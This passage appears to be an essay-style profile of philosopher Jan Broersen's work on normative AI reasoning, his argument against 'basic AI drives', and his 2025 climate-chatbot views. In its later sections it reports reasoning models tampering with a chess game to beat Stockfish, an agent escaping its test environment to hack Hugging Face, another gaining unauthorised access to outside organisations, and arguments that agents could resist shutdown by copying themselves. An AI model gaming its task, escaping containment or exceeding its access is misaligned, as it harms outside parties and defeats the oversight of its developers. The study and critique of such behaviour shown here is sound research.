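
Dargasz's agent ranks its rules instead of giving them numerical weights, and its feedback comes from a designated authority instead of society at large, which answers the question of whose complaints count. Unlike the REINS proposal, the thesis includes a working prototype and experiments, in which the agent learned its duties and acted on them. But the judge in the experiments was a program with fixed rules, so they don't show how the method would work with real people, who disagree and contradict themselves. The agent's behavior also depends heavily on the judge. Dargasz considers it arguably sound for the agent to push one person off the bridge to rescue another if it has learned to rank rescue higher, but a different judge would have taught it the opposite.

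The similarity doesn't show that REINS influenced the thesis, because both projects could draw on the work of the philosopher John Horty. Dargasz takes the formal treatment of reasons from Horty. Broersen had worked on Horty's puzzles about knowledge and obligation, and Horty was listed as a speaker for the REINS symposium.

### From computer science to a chair in philosophy

Broersen moved from computer science to philosophy while REINS was running. In 2014 he was an associate professor in Utrecht's computer science department, which hosted the project. By December 2018 the philosophy department hosted it, and he was signing his messages from the Theoretical Philosophy Group. From 2017 to 2021 he also took part in The Digital Turn in Epistemology, a project on how people acquire mathematical knowledge through digital tools.

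Utrecht University dates Broersen's inaugural lecture, which traditionally marks the start of a Dutch professorship, to 11 May 2020. In the announcement of a lecture, *Responsible Machines?* (2022), he gave a reason for studying AI from the humanities. AI had long been the domain of theorists, he remarked, but many of their techniques now worked in the real world and raised new questions about people and society.

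### BOID* and help with keeping intentions

Broersen's next large project was about users' intentions, and specifically weakness of will. He led it with Henk Aarts, a psychologist at Utrecht, with funding from the Dutch Research Council (NWO). Utrecht University dates it from January 2021 to December 2024, but the project's own page, Utrecht University's *Funding*, gives an end date of 1 April 2025. People who want to drink less or stop putting things off often ask friends to remind them, or stick notes on the fridge. According to Utrecht University's *Empowering Human Intentions through Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers wanted to find out whether AI could do this better by learning a person's habits and reporting which ones get in the way of their goals.

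To state such reports precisely, they needed a model of how intentions form, so Broersen returned to BOID, the agent model he had helped develop twenty years earlier. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) call the new version BOID*. It corrects a flaw that the philosopher Richmond Thomason had illustrated with decaffeinated coffee. An agent desires decaf and believes that it can have decaf only if there is some. Written as a forward rule, the belief becomes "if I have decaf, decaf is available". The desire adds "I have decaf" to the agent's conclusions, and the belief rule then adds "decaf is available", so the agent concludes that there is decaf because it wants some. Ranking beliefs above desires doesn't help, since no belief contradicts the desire.

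In BOID*, desires and obligations therefore run backwards, from a purpose to what it requires: "in order to have decaf, decaf must be available". This is a form of abduction, which reasons from a result to what would account for it. The agent forms the intention to have decaf if it is available, and draws no conclusion about whether it is. The full procedure has three stages:

1. Starting from its observations, the agent applies its beliefs and earlier intentions to find its current goals.
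2. Starting from purposes that need no further reason, it works back to the actions and conditions they require. It excludes chains that depend on something it firmly believes to be false, and keeps the highest-ranked of the rest.
3. It adds the intentions that the remaining chains support, drops those it can't carry out, and reduces the priority of those that a more important purpose overrides.

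Pandžić and colleagues apply this to an agent who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. In the first stage, the agent still has the goal of going to lunch. In the second, it finds two chains: keeping promises requires meeting the friend, and saving lives requires helping the child. Saving lives ranks higher, so in the third stage the agent forms the intention to help and reduces the priority of the lunch to zero. In the original BOID, a programmer would have ranked "help" above "meet" directly. BOID* links that choice to the values behind it, which makes the decision easier to explain. But the programmer still has to rank saving lives above keeping promises, and nothing in the model justifies that ranking.

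The new version also partly solves the old problem of the white fence that the agent wants to be green. Under the paper's definitions, the agent can work back from a green fence to painting it and adopt painting as an intention. But "the fence is green" still can't be one of its current goals, because it contradicts what the agent sees. The rules still don't include times.

The project later produced a usable program. Utrecht University's *BOID smart scheduling tool* describes how the program plans a researcher's visit to a conference. A neural network compares the conference topics with the researcher's Google Scholar profile and with keywords the researcher has chosen. The tool derives obligations from the profile and desires from the keywords, and BOID then resolves the conflicts. If the rules leave a tie, which the original BOID handled poorly, the program prompts the user for input.

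The university calls the tool fully interpretable because every decision can be traced to a belief, an obligation, an intention or a desire. This is true of the reasoning, but the tool assigns obligations and desires only when a similarity score from a neural network passes a threshold. The tool also infers what people are obliged to attend from their past papers, which is a stretch. Still, it combines symbolic reasoning with machine learning, as the REINS team had hoped to do, and it doesn't need an expert to write every rule.

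The researchers have since looked for a definition of intention that doesn't start from rules. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026) propose a blueprint for a model based on five measurable features of intentional action: the level of conflict, cognitive control, memory, how far the action originates in the agent, and the complexity of its pattern. They express these as relations between an agent, its environment and its past actions, and intend them for both artificial and biological agents. If the measures work, people might be able to use them to assess the intentions of a system whose rules nobody can read, which the approach in the REINS report could not do.

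Broersen still holds the Utrecht chair. According to Utrecht University, he teaches a course called Philosophy for AI in the bachelor's programme in AI. He also teaches philosophy tutorials and an introductory course for honours students in the humanities.

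## Public views on AI risk, 2014 to 2025

While leading REINS, Broersen commented in public on whether AI is dangerous. Most of these comments were short posts on the project's blog, though its news page also lists interviews with the broadcaster RTL-Z and the engineering magazine De Ingenieur. For most of this period, he thought people should worry about handing responsibilities to machines, but he didn't think machines would take over.

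Broersen took this position as early as December 2014. In REINS's *The threats of AI in the news again*, a comment on a CNN article, he discussed the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one, faster and faster. He wrote that the "doomsday philosophers" had never managed to explain to him why this would happen, and that maybe human intelligence would explode faster. He added that even without an explosion, there was reason to worry about "our tendency to outsource responsibilities to machines".

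That last point holds whatever one thinks of an intelligence explosion. A hospital that lets a program decide who gets a bed already has the problem. Broersen's doubt about the explosion is harder to assess because he doesn't say which step of the argument fails. The usual argument is that if AI can design AI, then a better AI is also a better designer. A sceptic could answer that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the process slows down. Broersen may have had something like this in mind, but his four-sentence post is too short to confirm it.

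### Machine learning and morality

In October 2017 a new version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, became the strongest player in the world after three days of playing against itself. The Guardian reported that the program had derived thousands of years of human knowledge of the game. In REINS's *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), Broersen objected that any such knowledge was entirely implicit. Human players can discuss their knowledge and write it down, but the only way to access AlphaGo's was to play against it.

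A year later he applied a similar scepticism to ethics. An article had suggested training AI to tell good from evil and then letting it teach us morality, on the grounds that a well-trained system would be free of human bias. In REINS's *Can we build artificial moral agents using machine learning?*, from October 2018, Broersen replied that this goes against all experience with such systems, which copy the biases of whoever supplies the training data and probably magnify them. They are also good at finding statistical relations but bad at finding causes. For example, a bank's program may learn that people from one district often default on their loans. Even if the cause is low wages, the program will turn down a well-paid applicant who lives there.

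Broersen thought the article's biggest mistake was probably the idea that morality is whatever a huge set of moral examples has in common. This objection goes deeper than the other two, which better data and methods might answer. A program trained on the moral judgements of a society that accepted slavery would have treated the abolitionists' views as errors in the data. But people also learn much of their morality from examples and then correct one another, and Broersen doesn't explain why a machine couldn't do the same. His own team later proposed that machines learn moral rules from feedback, though in a form that people could read and check.

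### The argument against "basic AI drives"

Broersen's most developed argument about AI risk is in a December 2018 post on the REINS blog, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*. A Vox article had led him to a paper by the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom also discusses in his book on superintelligence.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that an AI system with harmless goals can still do harm. By a drive he meant a tendency that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless their designers counteract it, such as protecting oneself or acquiring resources. The argument assumes only that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has ample resources, so it doesn't require a survival instinct. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrated this with chess. A machine can't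 play chess while it is switched off, so one whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. He complained that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while very smart people kept arguing against it.

Broersen's argument against it has four steps:

1. Programs have goals only in a manner of speaking. A chess program is an algorithm that goes through a set of options, and the goal of winning belongs to the people who wrote it. Broersen is willing to talk as if the program had goals, which philosophers call taking the intentional stance, because designers find it useful.
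2. A goal in this sense has meaning only within the program's search space, the set of options that the program is built to consider.
3. People define the search space. For a chess program it is the game of chess, whether the program uses hand-written rules, a neural network or simulated evolution.
4. Therefore a chess program can't pursue its goal by means outside chess, however much computing power it has. Broersen calls this "impossible by definition".

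A chess engine in a losing position compares a few dozen legal moves and the positions they lead to. It never evaluates cutting the power to its opponent's computer, because that isn't a chess move. On a faster machine, the engine would search further ahead, but still only through chess positions.

Broersen then considered the obvious reply that the search space might also include actions outside chess. He thought this begged the question, since a program that people build with options beyond the game may of course find the tactics Omohundro describes. He wrote that if we teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, we shouldn't be surprised "when it kills its chess opponent".

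He ended by asking what the search space of human intelligence would be, and doubted that the question made sense. A completely general space would have to be infinite in so many ways, including concepts, time and experiences, that he couldn't see how anything could manage it. This may explain why he treated the drone as a special case rather than a sign of where AI was going.

In the CORDIS summary of its final report, the REINS team wrote that warnings of AI taking over or eliminating our lives "have no ground" and vastly overestimate what AI is and will be capable of. The team saw the overestimation itself as the danger, because people who think too highly of machines give them responsibilities the machines can't handle.

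### Does it apply to general agents?

Broersen is right about chess engines, but he took Omohundro's paper to be about "AIs of the kind we already have", including simple chess algorithms, when it was about sufficiently advanced systems. In a talk on the paper, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot, which acts in a world that contains its own off switch. His choice of chess did invite the misunderstanding, and his case was mostly informal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called such arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to support them with mathematical models.

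The more important question is whether Broersen's argument covers agents that can do many things from the start. A typical agent today is a language model with access to a computer. It proposes its next action based on what it learned in training, and nobody has listed the actions it may consider. *The shutdown problem*, a philosophy paper that builds on Omohundro, mentions a system that can play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It argues that future digital agents could resist shutdown by copying themselves to new servers or blocking access to their power source, and that many different goals would give them a reason to do so.

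In 2025 Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues tested something close to Broersen's own example. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, they told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player or any of the models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 did this without any prompting, while the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. Schneier's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* describes a case in which OpenAI's o1-preview was losing and wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

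Whether this was cheating is debatable, because the models were told to win but not how. Either way, they pursued a goal in chess by means other than chess moves, which Broersen had said was impossible for a chess program.

The incidents of summer 2026 were more serious, and this time affected outside organisations. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays these details from Euronews and adds that both companies voluntarily disclosed documents about the incidents. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission could open formal investigations as early as December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

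Broersen could reply that these agents never left their search space. If an agent hacked Hugging Face, then doing so was always one of its options, as killing was one of the drone's. But "search space" then means everything the agent can do, not just what people meant it to do. The two are the same for a chess engine, which is why the argument works there. They were different for the OpenAI agent, which could get out of the test environment its developers meant it to stay in. The claim that no agent leaves its search space is false if the term means what people intended, and if it means everything the agent can do, the claim is trivially true and gives no reassurance.

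The first premise holds but doesn't help the argument, since a break-in does the same damage whether the agent has real goals or only behaves as if it had. The second holds in the weak sense that no agent can pursue a plan it can't represent. The third fails for general agents, because people choose an agent's training, tools and permissions but don't define the set of things it will consider. The conclusion therefore holds for chess engines and other narrow programs. Broersen introduced the drone as an exception, but it is a better model of current agents than the chess engine is.

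This evidence is enough to reject the claim that warnings about AI are groundless, but it does not prove Omohundro right about drives in general. Tampering with a chess game differs from resisting shutdown or gathering resources, and an agent may break into a computer for many reasons. People do overestimate machines, as the REINS team feared, but in the OpenAI case it seems more likely that the agent was underestimated, since the test environment was too weak to hold it.

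Broersen's older worry about responsibility has held up much better. He returned to it in September 2022 in *Responsible Machines?*, a public lecture in Maastricht. According to the announcement, he planned to argue that machine responsibility differs from human responsibility, that this difference obliges people to program their machines responsibly, and that they need logic to do so. After the 2026 incidents, the EU's AI Office sent its questions to the two companies, and legal experts disagreed about whether the EU's AI Act applied. REINS set out to make precise the question of who has to answer for harm that a machine did and nobody ordered.

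### Chatbots as a climate ally

By 2025 Broersen was defending a kind of AI that he had earlier doubted. On 9 October he gave a lecture called "Flipping the script: AI as climate ally" at a festival in the Utrecht University library (Utrecht University, *One Book One Campus*, 2025). In an interview about the idea a few days later, he told DUB, the university's news site, that he likes to approach things from a different angle and had never thought he would advocate for AI as a climate ally.

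According to DUB's *I never thought I'd ever portray AI as a climate ally*, Broersen argued that people base their opinions on much less information than language models are trained on, and are easier to influence. No human can read more than a tiny fraction of the billions of texts in a model's training data. In a model, extreme opinions and conspiracy theories tend to even out. Chatbots can be wrong, he said, "but humans tend to be wrong more often". He reasoned that people who ask chatbots about the climate will therefore mostly get the scientific consensus, and may vote accordingly. Politicians who use chatbots to prepare for debates may also move toward that consensus.

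This is a clear change from 2018, when he expected machine learning to magnify bias and wrote in REINS's *Neural network hardware is coming* that he was "not a believer in the omnipotence of data-driven approaches". In an earlier REINS blog post, he had called fighting fake news with AI far harder than many people think. In 2025 he hoped that chatbots would counter some fake news just by answering questions.

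Broersen's change of view is partly reasonable. He had complained that AlphaGo couldn't put its knowledge into words, and chatbots can. He had also denied that an average over many texts could amount to morality, which is a different question from whether humans are warming the climate. Scientists agree that they are, so an average may come close to the truth there. But he didn't explain why bias should now shrink with more data. He told DUB only that biases are "somehow outpaced", and a reader commenting on the interview complained that he never says how.

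The interviewer asked whether a company could train its AI to favour certain views. Broersen answered that it could try, by giving the finished model special prompts, but would then have to work against everything the model already knows. He did not mention a stronger method: companies also train their models further after the first round, and can reward the answers they prefer.

His example was Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. When Grok joined X in 2023, its answers matched the scientific consensus and named Musk as the biggest spreader of climate misinformation. According to the same interview, however, Grok has reportedly become more likely to deny climate change than its competitors. *Just because we can, doesn't mean we should*, a critical reply in the same paper, DUB, argues that the example undermines Broersen's point because someone did modify the system. This objection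 seems right. Grok's early answers suggest that broad training moves a model towards the consensus, but its later ones suggest that an owner can reverse this.

The reply also argues that people deny climate change because accepting it conflicts with their identity or interests, not because they lack knowledge, so a better-informed chatbot won't persuade them. But this objection applies mainly to committed deniers, and Broersen expected chatbots to help especially people immersed in social media, some of whom may simply be misinformed. Neither Broersen nor the reply cites evidence on whether chatbots change deniers' minds.

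Chatbots may also remain biased about how to respond to climate change, even after broad training. Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025) describes a study in which chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic favoured modest, incremental measures. Asked who was most responsible for environmental problems, the chatbots mainly named governments. A model can be accurate about warming and still be politically biased, and training it on more text won't remove the bias if most of the text shares it.

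The reply lists further costs that Broersen passed over or treated briefly, among them water use, copyright and the power of a few technology companies. He did discuss energy, saying he didn't know whether better-informed voters would make up for the electricity AI consumes, but hoped a crash would reduce the number of AI companies and so the energy they use. He called the current investment "a house of cards that will collapse at some point" and predicted many companies would go bankrupt, because people don't produce new data fast enough to justify the money.

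As of early December 2026, the general collapse he predicted has not happened, but he gave no date, so it still could. His reason is doubtful, though, because AI systems don't learn only from new human data. The AlphaGo version he wrote about in 2017 had learned by playing against itself, and developers now train reasoning models partly by having them attempt problems whose answers a computer can check. A crash also might not save much energy if, as the reader who commented on the interview expected, bankruptcies left fewer American companies running the same services.

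Broersen told DUB that he was an optimist, and gave one reason from computer science and another from the philosopher Karl Popper. A delivery program that knows only one route will try a new one if it assumes the new route is fast, but if it assumes the route is slow, it may never learn otherwise. Optimistic programs are sometimes completely wrong, as Broersen acknowledged, but they are more active. Optimism is a good rule for the delivery program, which loses a few minutes at worst and can go back to the old route the next day. It is much less safe for climate change or powerful AI, where some mistakes may be impossible to undo.
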